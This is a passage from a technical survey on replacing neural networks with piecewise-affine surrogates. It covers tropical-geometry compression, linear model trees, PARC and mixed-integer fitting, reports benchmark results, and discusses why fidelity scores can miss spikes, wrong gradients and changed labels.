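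The bound for the whole network is exact only under conditions that Fotopoulos and colleagues consider very unlikely. One input would have to cause the worst error in every layer, the signal would have to follow the direction each matrix stretches most, and all the errors would have to point the same way. The formula also contains an unspecified constant raised to the power of the layer's position, so it does not give a number for a particular network. It is more useful for judging which layers are risky to compress, although the researchers did not use it for this in their experiments either.

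### Tests on MNIST

Four tropical methods have been tested on small convolutional networks for MNIST. Smyrnis and Maragos (2020) used approximate division of tropical polynomials in *Multiclass Neural Network Minimization via Tropical Newton Polytope Approximation*. In *On the Decision Boundaries of Neural Networks*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) tried to preserve the boundaries between classes rather than the outputs. For a network with two outputs and no biases, they proved that the edges of a polytope built from two zonotopes determine a set that contains the decision boundary. Removing a neuron that doesn't affect this polytope changes no classifications, though it may change the scores.

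The table shows test accuracy in percent. The first two result columns come from Alfarra and colleagues, and the last two from Fotopoulos and colleagues, who compressed only the final linear layer. The networks are not identical, so small differences between the two pairs of columns mean little.

| Neurons kept | Smyrnis and Maragos | Alfarra and colleagues | Misiakos and colleagues | TropNNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
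| 100% | 98.60 | 98.84 | 98.54 | 98.54 |
| 50% | 95.52 | 98.71 | 97.85 | 98.49 |
| 25% | 91.04 | 98.36 | 96.69 | 98.36 |
| 10% | 92.79 | 97.99 | 96.25 | 97.96 |
| 5% | 92.93 | 94.91 | 95.17 | 97.06 |

TropNNC clearly improves on the averaging method it builds on. With 5% of the neurons kept, the gap is larger on Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of clothing images, where TropNNC reaches 87.4% accuracy and the averaging method reaches 81.5%. The original network reaches 89.2%. TropNNC beats the decision-boundary method only at the smallest size.

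Fotopoulos and colleagues also compared TropNNC with ThiNet, a pruning method that uses training data to find the neurons or filters contributing least to the next layer. They gave ThiNet 5,000 training images and TropNNC none. On a fully connected network with about 567,000 weights and hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 neurons, TropNNC kept higher accuracy than ThiNet on both datasets. On a small convolutional network, TropNNC did as well as ThiNet or better.

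### Tests on CIFAR and ImageNet

The comparison with ThiNet continued on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where TropNNC matched or beat ThiNet on the linear layers of AlexNet, an older image classifier, and matched it on the convolutional layers of a VGG network. The VGG tests removed at most 30% of the neurons. No network was fine-tuned after compression, which probably makes the losses larger than they would be in practice. For randomized methods, the experimenters ran each compression five times and tested the best result, which may inflate the scores slightly.

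Another version of TropNNC merges neurons that are closer together than a threshold, so some layers shrink more than others. Fotopoulos and colleagues compared it with CUP, which also clusters similar channels but keeps one channel from each cluster instead of merging them. Neither method uses training data. The table shows results for VGG on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) | Accuracy |
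|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.7 | 0.63 | 93.64% |
| CUP | 6.24 | 0.46 | 92.41% |
| TropNNC | 5.22 | 0.46 | 93.58% |
| CUP | 4.62 | 0.42 | 67.91% |
| TropNNC | 3.61 | 0.42 | 93.02% |
| CUP | 3.61 | 0.39 | 16.02% |
| TropNNC | 2.75 | 0.39 | 91.71% |
| TropNNC | 1.76 | 0.33 | 69.95% |

With 3.61 million parameters, a quarter of the original number, the TropNNC network loses 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. The CUP network of the same size is only about as accurate as random guessing among ten classes. Merging neurons thus preserves much more accuracy here than selecting one of them, though CUP might recover much of its accuracy with retraining. TropNNC's accuracy also drops sharply at smaller sizes, by more than 20 points between 2.75 and 1.76 million parameters.

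The alternating adjustment of weights matters most near that limit. Without it, a network of 1.80 million parameters had an accuracy of only 34.9%.

The results for ResNet18 on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, are much weaker.

| Method | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.69 | 3.64 | 69.75% |
| CUP | 11.66 | 3.58 | 66.80% |
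| TropNNC | 11.66 | 3.48 | 68.95% |
| CUP | 11.49 | 3.38 | 53.40% |
| TropNNC | 11.46 | 3.25 | 61.30% |
| CUP | 11.17 | 3.15 | 28.45% |
| TropNNC | 10.98 | 2.92 | 41.65% |
| TropNNC, other threshold | 9.84 | 3.46 | 59.15% |

TropNNC still does better than CUP, but it loses 8.5 points when it removes 2% of the parameters. The threshold in the last row mainly compresses the final layers, which contain many parameters but need few operations. It removes 16% of the parameters and loses 10.6 points.

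Fotopoulos and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why ResNet18's skip connections, which VGG lacks, might cause trouble. The first is that writing a skip connection as $x=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ adds two neurons per input to the layer, so the method must remove all of those before it saves anything. The second is that the best approximation of the part beside the skip connection may not be the best one for the whole block. The numerical example for the second hypothesis mistakenly gives $1-\tfrac34$ as $-\tfrac14$. With the correct value, the two approximations it compares have equal errors. The dataset also changed from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, so the skip connections may not be the main cause.

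All these experiments measure task accuracy and network size, but none of them count regions, measure how closely the compressed network's outputs match the original's, or report values of the error bound. The compressed networks probably have fewer regions because they have fewer neurons, but how many fewer is unknown.

### Limiting the number of pieces directly

*Revisiting Tropical Polynomial Division* (Kordonis and Maragos, 2025) uses the same split into $p-q$ but limits the number of affine functions instead of the number of neurons, replacing each of the two convex functions with a maximum of a few affine functions. The method assigns each input in a sample to the affine function that is largest there. A linear program then raises each affine function as far as possible on the inputs assigned to it, while keeping it at or below the original convex function on the whole sample. The two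 steps repeat, and the total error on the sample never increases.

If each maximum has $m$ terms, the difference has at most $m^2$ convex regions, one for each pair of terms. This limits the region count directly, which TropNNC does not do.

Kordonis and Maragos tested the method on a VGG-like network for CIFAR-10, where they replaced a layer that has 2,048 inputs and 1,024 neurons. The task was to tell two of the ten classes apart, such as cars and trucks. With five terms in each maximum, the replacement has about 20,500 parameters instead of 2.1 million, and they report a minimal loss of accuracy. The replacement has at most 25 regions in the space of the layer's inputs. The convolutional layers before it are unchanged, so the number of regions in the space of images can be far higher. They fitted the replacement using only 200 training images and gave no worst-case bound.

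Other recent work uses the same geometry for different purposes. *On Deterministically Computing Total Variation Distance via Zonotope Compression* (2026) addresses a problem about probability distributions. Like TropNNC, it merges segments of nearly the same direction, but it first stretches the zonotope to be about equally wide in every direction, which gives a guarantee on the relative error. *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* (2026) applies zonotopes to fine-tuning a network without losing what it has learned. According to *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth* (2026), tropical studies have mostly covered networks with a fixed structure, not mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some of their parts.

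## Training a new piecewise-affine model on the network's outputs

We can also build a surrogate from the network's outputs alone. We choose a set of inputs, record the network's output for each, and fit a new model with a chosen number of pieces to these pairs. This optimises fidelity to the network directly, whereas Aletheia refits its models to the true labels. We can also use the network to label as many inputs as we like. The student networks in the optimisation tests also learned from the original network's outputs, but had no limit on their number of regions.

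The result depends heavily on which inputs we choose. For example, the sawtooth $T^{10}$ is zero at all 65 points $0, 1/64, 2/64, \dots, 1$, so the zero function fits this sample perfectly, but its error between the points reaches 1. A denser sample makes such a failure less likely, but outputs at finitely many points cannot rule it out.

### Trees with an affine model in each leaf

Like the trees that Schlüter compiles from networks, a linear model tree sorts inputs by a series of tests and holds an affine map in every leaf. If each test involves only one input variable, such as whether $x_3$ is at most 0.7, the leaves are boxes, so the tree has one convex region per leaf. For a network $N$ and sample inputs $x_i$, the aim is to minimise

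$$\sum_i \big\|N(x_i) - A_{\ell(x_i)}\,x_i - c_{\ell(x_i)}\big\|^2,$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the leaf that contains $x$, and the number of leaves has a fixed limit.

Finding the best tree is NP-complete, so the usual algorithms are greedy. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, use this one:

1. Start with a single leaf that contains the whole sample.
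2. For each leaf, try a grid of thresholds on each input variable. Fit an affine map by least squares on both sides of each threshold, and note the split with the smallest total error.
3. Carry out the split that improves the fit most, provided that both new leaves contain enough samples.
4. Repeat until the tree reaches the maximum number of leaves or no valid split remains.

They also randomly shift the thresholds and the scores of the candidate splits by up to 2%, so that repeated runs produce different trees and the best one can be kept.

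With two leaves and evenly spread inputs, the best split for the example $f$ on $[0,3]$ is at $x=1.105$. The two maps are about $0.987x+0.005$ and $0.004x+1.091$, and the worst-case error is 0.043. That is slightly better than $g$ and clearly better than the 0.069 from merging regions with similar coefficients. The two lines meet at the split because both must miss $f$ by the same amount there, or moving the split would reduce the error, and here both lie above $f$. With several inputs, trees usually have jumps, because a single threshold applies to an entire face of a box and the maps on the two sides rarely agree all along it.

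Boxes also fit a network's slanted boundaries poorly. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ has two affine pieces on the unit square, separated by a diagonal. If a leaf contains a stretch of the diagonal that spans a width $s$, it also contains the square around that stretch, and the three-point test along the square's other diagonal gives an error of at least $s/4$. A tolerance of $\varepsilon$ therefore requires at least $1/(4\varepsilon)$ leaves, or 25 for a tolerance of 0.01. Tests on combinations of inputs would avoid this, but they take longer to find and are harder to read.

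### A tree for a docking controller

Gjærum and colleagues approximated a network that steers a simulated vessel into a berth in Trondheim harbour. It was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a controller for good outcomes. The network has nine inputs, two hidden layers of 400 ReLUs and five outputs, which set the forces and angles of the thrusters. A final tanh keeps the outputs within limits, so the network is piecewise affine only before that step.

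Their first tree had 681 leaves. To find enough data in difficult areas, they let the tree steer the vessel, collected more samples from the episodes in which it failed, and built a new tree. The main change in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) was to restrict the order of the splits. The search first tries the vessel's position and heading relative to the berth, then the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle, and finally the vessel's speeds. The table shows errors against the network as a percentage of each output's range, from the best to the worst of the five outputs. The first row comes from a different set of test episodes.

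| Tree | Leaves | Average absolute error | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free splits, repeated sampling | 681 | 7.6–9.3% | 11–16% |
| Free splits | 467 | 3.8–7.8% | 6.8–11.2% |
| Ordered splits | 100 | 1.8–2.7% | 4.0–5.5% |
| Ordered splits | 312 | 1.3–2.1% | 3.5–4.6% |

A tree with ordered splits and 100 leaves did better than an unrestricted tree with 467. Restricting the splits cannot improve the best possible tree, so this result suggests that the unrestricted search ended far from the optimum. A greedy search misses a split that becomes useful only after one that looks bad. The number of leaves in a greedy tree is therefore a weak guide to how many are needed to approximate the network.

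Increasing the number of leaves from 100 to 312 reduced the average errors by 17% to 28%. For a smooth function of eight inputs (the trees don't use the ninth, which only records a collision), the error should fall in proportion to $p^{-1/4}$ for $p$ pieces, which would give a 25% reduction here. Two trees are too few to establish this rate, but if it holds, halving the 312-leaf tree's error would take about 5,000 leaves.

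For the trees with ordered splits, the standard deviations are 1.7 to 2.8 times the average absolute errors. This suggests that most errors are small and a few are large. The large ones matter for a controller because one bad action near the quay can cause a collision. When the 681-leaf tree steered the vessel, it failed about 3% more often than the network. The two behaved most differently in episodes where the network failed.

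Gjærum and colleagues leave the steering to the network and run the tree alongside it, using the coefficients of the current leaf to show how much each input contributed to each action. This is fast enough to use in real time, but even the smallest tree is too large for a person to understand as a whole. With eight inputs and five outputs, 100 leaves have 4,500 coefficients. The 312-leaf tree has about 14,000, compared with about 166,000 weights and biases in the network.

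### Other tree surrogates

*Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) compares four algorithms for building such trees, and the choice of algorithm also made a large difference there. The trees imitated a linear model and XGBoost, a method that adds up many small trees, rather than neural networks. In a simulated task with 1,000 training points, MOB and CTree produced many more leaves than SLIM and GUIDE and still had lower fidelity.

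Removing splits after a tree has grown can also help. Green and Sheppard (2024), in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, trained trees to imitate networks that predict the future reward of each possible action. Pruning the finished trees from the bottom up brought their predictions closer to the networks' predictions. Stopping the growth early had little or no consistent effect.

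Harder control tasks seem to need many leaves. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) allowed up to 1,024 leaves and obtained rewards similar to the network's in most environments, but much lower ones for HalfCheetah and Walker2D, two simulated running and walking robots. According to the paper, this is probably because of the limit on leaves. In the LunarLander task, the tree earned far more reward than the network it imitated, so it was not a faithful copy.

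Trees with a constant in each leaf suit networks that select from a short list of actions. For controllers with 50 inputs, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) used trees with about 1,800 leaves at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20, fitted to 100,000 recorded decisions. For continuous outputs, one affine map can often cover a region that would need many constants. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) limits each leaf's affine controller to a few inputs to keep it readable.

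Using only the network's outputs may also make the search harder than necessary. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) considers networks that implicitly compute a decision tree. If the tree's intermediate results are linear functions of the network's internal activations, an algorithm with access to those activations can recover a tree in polynomial time. The best known algorithms that learn from data or outputs alone are slower. However, a trained network may not satisfy the linearity condition.

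### Alternating between assigning and fitting

Piecewise-affine regression doesn't restrict regions to boxes. *Piecewise linear regression and classification* (Bemporad, 2021) presents PARC, an algorithm that jointly fits $K$ affine maps and the boundaries between them. Piece $j$ applies wherever $\omega_j\cdot x+\gamma_j$ is the largest of $K$ affine scores, so the regions are convex and their boundaries can slant in any direction. For example, two such regions represent $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ exactly.

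Let $z_i$ be the piece assigned to sample point $x_i$, and let $y_i$ be the output to imitate. Apart from small penalties on large coefficients, PARC minimises

$$\sum_i \Big[\big(y_i-a_{z_i}\cdot x_i-b_{z_i}\big)^2+\sigma\,V(x_i,z_i)\Big], \qquad V(x,j)=-\log\frac{e^{\omega_j\cdot x+\gamma_j}}{\sum_k e^{\omega_k\cdot x+\gamma_k}}.$$

The first term measures how well the assigned map fits the point. The second is large if the point lies deep inside another piece's region. This second term matters when the same affine formula fits in two separate places. With $\sigma=0$, the algorithm would put both places in the same piece, although any convex region containing both must also contain everything between them.

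PARC starts by grouping nearby inputs with k-means and then repeats three steps.

1. Fit an affine map to the points in each group by least squares.
2. Fit the scores $\omega_j\cdot x+\gamma_j$ so that they predict each point's group from its position.
3. Move each point to the piece with the smallest value in the square brackets above.

No step can increase the objective, and the points can be assigned in only finitely many ways, so the process must stop. Bemporad proves that it stops at a local minimum. This minimum depends on the initial groups and may not be the best solution. For the example $f$ with two pieces and $\sigma=0$, the tree's two lines are such a stopping point, because each input is already assigned to the line that fits it better.

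The final regions may not separate the groups perfectly, so a last step can refit each region's affine function to the points that fall in that region. The surrogate may still jump at the boundaries between regions, as a tree does.

Bemporad measured the effect of $K$ on a known function of two inputs,

$$\sin\!\big(4x_1-5(x_2-\tfrac12)^2\big)+2x_2,$$

with 800 points for fitting and 200 for testing. He also encoded each surrogate as a mixed-integer program with one switch per piece, and timed a search for an input at which the surrogate's output is as close as possible to 3.

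| Pieces | $R^2$ on test points | Variance not reproduced | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.548 | 45.2% | – |
| 3 | 0.883 | 11.7% | 8 ms |
| 5 | 0.981 | 1.9% | 29 ms |
| 8 | 0.993 | 0.7% | 85 ms |
| 12 | 0.997 | 0.3% | 251 ms |
| 30 | 0.999 | 0.1% | 1,420 ms |

From 5 to 12 pieces, the unexplained variance falls roughly as $1/K^2$, where $K$ is the number of pieces. This matches the theory for a smooth function of two inputs, in which the error before squaring falls as $1/K$. Going from 12 to 30 pieces makes the search more than five times slower and explains 0.2 percentage points more of the variance. A trained network that is close to a smooth function of two inputs should give a similar curve, but Bemporad did not test PARC on a network's outputs.

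His other tests used real and simulated datasets with up to about 50 numerical inputs after encoding. Too many pieces sometimes led to overfitting. One air-pollution dataset had 400 training points and 29 inputs, so a model with 12 affine maps had 360 coefficients. The training score rose from 0.25 with one piece to 0.77 with 12, but the score on new data was poor. This should be a smaller problem for surrogates, because the network can label more inputs and always gives the same output for the same input.

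Bemporad also compared PARC with small ReLU networks that need the same number of switches. On one dataset with five inputs, PARC with ten pieces had a training $R^2$ of 0.933, and a network with ten hidden ReLUs had 0.942. With five inputs, ten ReLUs in one layer can produce up to 638 regions. If the surrogate is meant for optimisation, a small network may therefore use its switches more efficiently than a list of ten pieces, even though it has far more regions.

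A surrogate used to find an optimum also doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. *Global and Preference-based Optimization with Mixed Variables using Piecewise Affine Surrogates* (2023) fits PARC to a few evaluations of an unknown function, uses the surrogate to choose the next input to evaluate, and fits again. Most of the samples end up in promising areas, so the surrogate becomes accurate there but only roughly accurate elsewhere. The same procedure could search for the best input to a network, but the resulting surrogate would explain the network as a whole poorly.

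### Exact fitting by mixed-integer programming

Trees and PARC can both get stuck in poor solutions. A mixed-integer program can find the best possible fit to a sample and prove that no better one exists. One way to set it up uses the difference of two convex functions that also appears in tropical geometry:

$$g(x)=\max_{j\le P^+}\big(a_j^+\cdot x+b_j^+\big)-\max_{k\le P^-}\big(a_k^-\cdot x+b_k^-\big).$$

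The user chooses $P^+$ and $P^-$. The surrogate is continuous and has at most $P^+P^-$ convex regions, and nobody has to specify their boundaries.

Kazda and Li introduced this formulation in 2021, and Ploussard, Li and Pavičević (2025) improved it in *Tightening the mixed integer linear formulation for the piecewise linear approximation*. Let $v_i^+$ be the value of the first maximum at the sample point $x_i$. For every $j$, the program requires

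$$v_i^+\ge a_j^+\cdot x_i+b_j^+, \qquad v_i^+\le a_j^+\cdot x_i+b_j^++M(1-\delta_{ij}),$$

where $M$ is a large constant and $\delta_{ij}$ is a switch. At least one switch per point must equal 1, which forces $v_i^+$ to equal one of the affine functions and thus their maximum. The second maximum has the same constraints with its own switches. Finally, $v_i^+-v_i^-$ must be within $e$ of the target output at every sample point, and the solver minimises $e$. Everything is linear because the unknowns are the coefficients, while the points $x_i$ are fixed numbers.

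The number of switches is the number of sample points times $P^++P^-$, so fitting a surrogate with eight affine functions to 121 points takes 968 switches. Fitting is much more demanding than optimising over a finished surrogate, which takes only about one switch per piece.

Ploussard and colleagues reduce the solver's work by ruling out needlessly steep pieces. With $d$ inputs, $d+1$ points determine an affine function. They prove that any fit can be tilted, without changing its values at the sample points, until each piece passes through at least $d+1$ of them. The solver can then consider only such fits, which allows a much smaller $M$ and bounds on the coefficients. The table compares solving times, with a two-hour limit, for an ordinary large $M$ and for the combination of improvements they recommend.

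| Data | Inputs | Points | $P^+$, $P^-$ | Ordinary $M$ | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2\sin x_1$ | 2 | 121 | 2, 6 | over 7,200 s | 2,554 s |
| $x_1^2-x_2^2$ | 2 | 64 | 3, 3 | 577 s | 200 s |
| Hydropower plant | 2 | 116 | 1, 5 | 9 s | 21 s |
| Gas compressor | 2 | 102 | 2, 4 | over 7,200 s | 303 s |
| $x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2$ | 3 | 64 | 8, 1 | 3,402 s | 160 s |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | 64 | 2, 4 | 2,740 s | 438 s |

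Preparation adds up to 38 seconds. Its number of steps grows like $N^{d+2}$ for $N$ points with $d$ inputs, so the paper considers it challenging beyond three inputs. For 100 samples from the docking controller, which has eight relevant inputs, $N^{d+2}$ would be $10^{20}$.

None of these targets is a neural network. The solver only minimises the largest error at the sample points, so even a provably optimal fit can be wrong between them, as the zero function is for the sawtooth. The method is best suited to networks with two or three inputs, or to checking how far a faster method is from the optimum on a small sample. The journal version, *Tightening the Difference-of-Convex Formulation for the Piecewise Linear Approximation in General Dimensions*, notes that training a ReLU network is much faster but gives no direct control over the maximum error or the number of pieces.

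Teichrib and Schulze Darup (2024), in *Piecewise regression via mixed-integer programming for MPC*, fit the same kind of function by least squares for use in control. They note that an alternative by Toriello and Vielma handles only convex functions, one by Bertsimas and Shioda can produce jumps and regions that are not polytopes, and one by Siahkamari and colleagues avoids switches but gives the surrogate one region per data point. To handle more data, Teichrib and Schulze Darup group nearby points and assign each group to one affine function, which reduces the number of switches but may exclude the best fit.

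### Networks with smooth activation functions

A network with a smooth activation function has no affine regions. We can still fit a piecewise-affine model to its outputs, but if we know the weights, we can also replace each neuron's activation function with one made of straight segments. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2020) call the result a linear approximation neural network in *Measuring Model Complexity of Neural Networks with Curve Activation Functions*. It has the same layers, weights and biases as the original, and every neuron has its own piecewise-affine activation function.

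The segments are tangents to the original curve. For tanh on $[-2,2]$, tangents at $-1.5$, 0 and 1.5 have a maximum error of 0.125, which occurs near $\pm0.77$, where neighbouring tangents cross. If a neuron's inputs stay between $-0.5$ and 0.5, the tangent at 0 is enough, with an error of at most 0.04. Such a neuron adds no boundaries, much like a stable ReLU.

To exploit these differences, the algorithm estimates from the training data how often each neuron takes each value. It starts with the tangent at 0 for every neuron. For each neuron, it tries 200 positions for the next tangent and finds the one that would reduce the neuron's expected error most. It then adds tangents to the neurons with the largest reductions and repeats this until the average difference between the two networks' outputs is at most $\lambda$, usually 0.1.

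The algorithm tries to minimise the total number of segments, because minimising regions directly is too hard. If neuron $j$ in layer $i$ has $k_{ij}$ segments, it has $k_{ij}-1$ breaks. With $L$ layers of $m_i$ neurons and $d$ inputs, the number of regions is at most

$$\prod_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{m_i}k_{ij}-m_i+1\Big)^{d}.$$

Greedy choices may not give the smallest total, and even the smallest total may not give the fewest regions. The method also gives neurons' errors the same weight in every layer, although Hu and colleagues find that later layers amplify errors from the early ones. They considered the exact weighting too complicated.

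Hu and colleagues counted regions for tanh networks with two inputs and layers of 32, 128 and 16 neurons, trained to separate two interlocking half-moons. The approximation had 45,772 regions after ordinary training, 382 with $\ell_1$ regularisation, and 182 with pruning of the most nonlinear neurons during training. These are different trained networks, so the reduction does not come from a better approximation of the same function. The results suggest that training can affect the number of regions more than the placement of the segments does. The upper bound is far above the count in each case. For the ordinary network it is about $3\times10^{13}$, if the reported logarithms are natural.

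Hu and colleagues copied the network's weights instead of training a student because two functions can agree on a dataset and differ elsewhere. Copying the weights preserves the network's structure, but their accuracy target is an average over the training data, so a neuron that receives unusually large inputs outside that data may be on a segment that fits badly.

Other methods place the segments differently. *Model reduction, machine learning based global optimisation* (2024) connects points on the tanh curve with straight lines, so that the network fits into a mixed-integer program. It repeatedly adds a point to the segment with the largest area between line and curve, and mirrors the result for negative inputs. Schwartz and colleagues instead find the best approximation with a fixed number of pieces whose breaks lie on a grid. For worst-case error, let $e(i,j)$ be the error of the best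 single piece between grid points $i$ and $j$, and let $E_k(j)$ be the smallest error achievable with $k$ pieces up to point $j$. Then

$$E_k(j)=\min_{i<j}\,\max\big\{E_{k-1}(i),\,e(i,j)\big\}.$$

Computing these values in order of increasing $k$ gives the optimum for the grid without trying every combination of breaks. A finer grid brings the result closer to the true optimum but takes longer.

### Attention and normalisation layers

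Replacing activation functions is not enough to make a transformer piecewise affine. In an attention layer, the output for a token is a weighted sum of vectors $v_t$, one for each token $t$ that it attends to:

$$\sum_t w_t\,v_t, \qquad w_t=\frac{e^{q\cdot k_t}}{\sum_u e^{q\cdot k_u}}.$$

The vectors $q$, $k_t$ and $v_t$ are affine functions of the layer's (normalised) input. The score $q\cdot k_t$ is therefore quadratic in that input, and multiplying $v_t$ by a weight that also depends on the input adds another product. Replacing the exponential function with a piecewise-affine one would remove neither product.

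Segments can approximate a product through the identity

$$xy=\tfrac14\big((x+y)^2-(x-y)^2\big),$$

which reduces it to two functions of one variable. If $x$ and $y$ lie between $-1$ and 1 and each square has $n$ pieces, the error is at most $1/n^2$, so a tolerance of 0.01 takes ten pieces per square. But there are a great many products. Take one attention head with 100 tokens, where $q$ and $k_t$ have 64 entries and each token attends only to itself and earlier ones. The scores alone involve about 320,000 products. Their errors add up within each score, and the exponential function turns an error of $\delta$ in a score into a factor of $e^{\delta}$.

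Golden's frozen weights avoid these products only at one input, and Ma and Wolfinger's exact description avoids them only for a single token.

Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a token's activations and divides by their standard deviation. The subtraction is linear, but the division depends on all the activations together, so no set of one-variable segments can replace it directly. One could approximate it in stages, as squares, a reciprocal square root and products.

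The approximation is hardest where the standard deviation is small. With only two activations, and without the small constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero, the output is $(1,-1)$ if the first activation is larger and $(-1,1)$ if the second is. This function has two constant pieces with a jump between them, which the added constant turns into a very steep slope. With hundreds of activations, the function is smoother in most places, but a small error in the standard deviation can still change every output of the layer. Hu and colleagues tested only fully connected networks, so their results do not show how many pieces an accurate approximation of a whole transformer would need.

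## What agreement on test data leaves out

A fidelity score is an average over test inputs. A surrogate with a high score may still lose the accuracy that made the network worth training, assign different labels, have different gradients, or behave differently on inputs that are rare in the test data.

### Losing the network's advantage

Eshbaugh tested the simplest surrogate, a single affine function fitted to the network's outputs. Each experiment compared a small ReLU network, this surrogate, and a baseline linear regression trained on the true answers. The linearity score $\lambda$ measures the surrogate's fidelity to the network.

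The first test was a sanity check on the curve $x\sin x$ with added noise, for $x$ between −4 and 4. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units predicted the data with an $R^2$ of 0.98. The baseline and the surrogate both had an $R^2$ of about −0.01, no better than predicting a constant, and $\lambda$ was also −0.01.

The second test used medical insurance costs and a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. The surrogate matched the network closely, with a fidelity of 0.92, but predicted the true costs worse than the baseline, a linear regression fitted without the network. On the true costs, $R^2$ was 0.87 for the network, 0.78 for the baseline and 0.67 for the surrogate.

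A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the network's errors are pure noise, unrelated to the inputs. The surrogate's mean squared error on the task is then the network's error plus the mean squared difference between surrogate and network, which gives

$$R^2_{\text{surrogate}} = \text{fidelity}\times R^2_{\text{network}}.$$

This holds for any number of pieces. With the insurance figures, a surrogate with a fidelity of $0.78/0.87\approx 0.90$ is no better than the baseline, and it needs a fidelity of 0.95 to keep half of the network's advantage. High fidelity means less the closer the baseline's score is to the network's. If the baseline scored 0.95 and the network 0.97, a surrogate with a fidelity of 0.98 would lose the whole advantage.

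By this formula, Eshbaugh's surrogate should have scored about 0.80 on the true costs, so 0.67 is surprisingly low. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits to the data used for scoring, the gap between 0.78 and 0.67 would imply that adding an affine function to the network could raise its $R^2$ from 0.87 to 0.98. Such an easy improvement is implausible, so part of the drop probably comes from details of the fitting or scoring. The main finding doesn't depend on that part of the drop, since the formula already predicts the loss of most of the advantage.

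The third test used California house prices and a network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of incomes and also tested them on the lowest and highest 10%. The errors are root mean squared errors against the true prices.

| Incomes | Fidelity | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
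| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity is about the same for middle and high incomes, but the surrogate is much less accurate than the network in one of these groups and more accurate in the other. Eshbaugh attributes the low fidelity at low incomes to the network being more nonlinear there. A narrower spread of outputs could also lower fidelity, because the score divides by the variance of the outputs.

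These results matter most to someone who uses a surrogate to learn about the data. Aletheia's models would be a problem for someone auditing the network, because they are fit to the true labels rather than the network's outputs.

### Spikes and ripples

A surrogate can also miss a large feature of the network itself. On $[0,1]$, let

$$N(x) = x + 1000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5) - 2000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.501) + 1000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.502).$$

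This network equals $x$ except for a spike of height 1 and width 0.002. The surrogate $g(x)=x$ has an average absolute error of 0.001 and an $R^2$ of 0.992, but a worst-case error of 1. A test set of 1,000 random inputs has a 13% chance of missing the spike, in which case the measured fidelity is perfect. With 100 inputs, the chance is 82%.

Both merging methods would remove this spike. Aletheia absorbs clusters with fewer than about 30 training examples, and only about two of 1,000 evenly spread examples would lie in the spike. Region reduction would merge the three neurons because their outputs are almost perfectly correlated and their states differ for at most 0.2% of inputs. Losing the spike may not matter for explaining the general trend, but it matters for finding the network's maximum. The surrogate's best input is $x=1$, where the network's output is 1, while the true maximum is 1.501.

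The surrogate's gradients can be wrong even when its worst-case error is tiny. If we replace the spike with a ripple of triangular teeth, each 0.001 high and 0.001 wide, the network's slope alternates between 3 and −1, while the slope of $g$ is always 1. The worst-case error is 0.001 and the $R^2$ is above 0.99999, but the surrogate's slope has the wrong sign on half of the inputs. The network's slope better explains the effect of a change much smaller than 0.001, and the surrogate's slope better explains the effect of larger changes.

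If the surrogate and the network are both affine on an interval of length $h$ and differ by at most $\varepsilon$ there, their slopes differ by at most $2\varepsilon/h$. Small errors therefore guarantee similar gradients only where the regions are wide.

Correlated inputs cause the same problem even when the functions have no ripples. Suppose two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data. The functions $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ then agree on every training and test example, although the first depends only on $x_1$ and the second only on $x_2$. We therefore can't use a fidelity score on such data to determine which explanation is right.

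### Changed labels

A classifier chooses the class with the highest score, so a small error can change the label when the top two scores are close. Suppose there are two classes, and the difference between their scores follows a normal distribution centred on zero. If the surrogate reproduces this difference with an $R^2$ of 0.99 and independent normal errors, the typical error is 10% of the standard deviation, and the share of changed labels is

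$$\frac{\arctan(0.1)}{\pi}\approx 3.2\%.$$

Raising $R^2$ to 0.9999 still leaves 0.3% of the labels changed, because the share of changed labels falls in proportion to the typical error, while $1-R^2$ falls with the square of that error.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found a similar relation in 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Reports on compression often use the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that grows with the square of a small change. The share of positions at which the most likely next token changed grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, but the factor varied from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and texts. At a divergence of 0.01, the most likely token could therefore change at 1.3% to 5.7% of positions. Total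 variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, predicted this share much better, and the median ratio of the share to total variation was 1.05.

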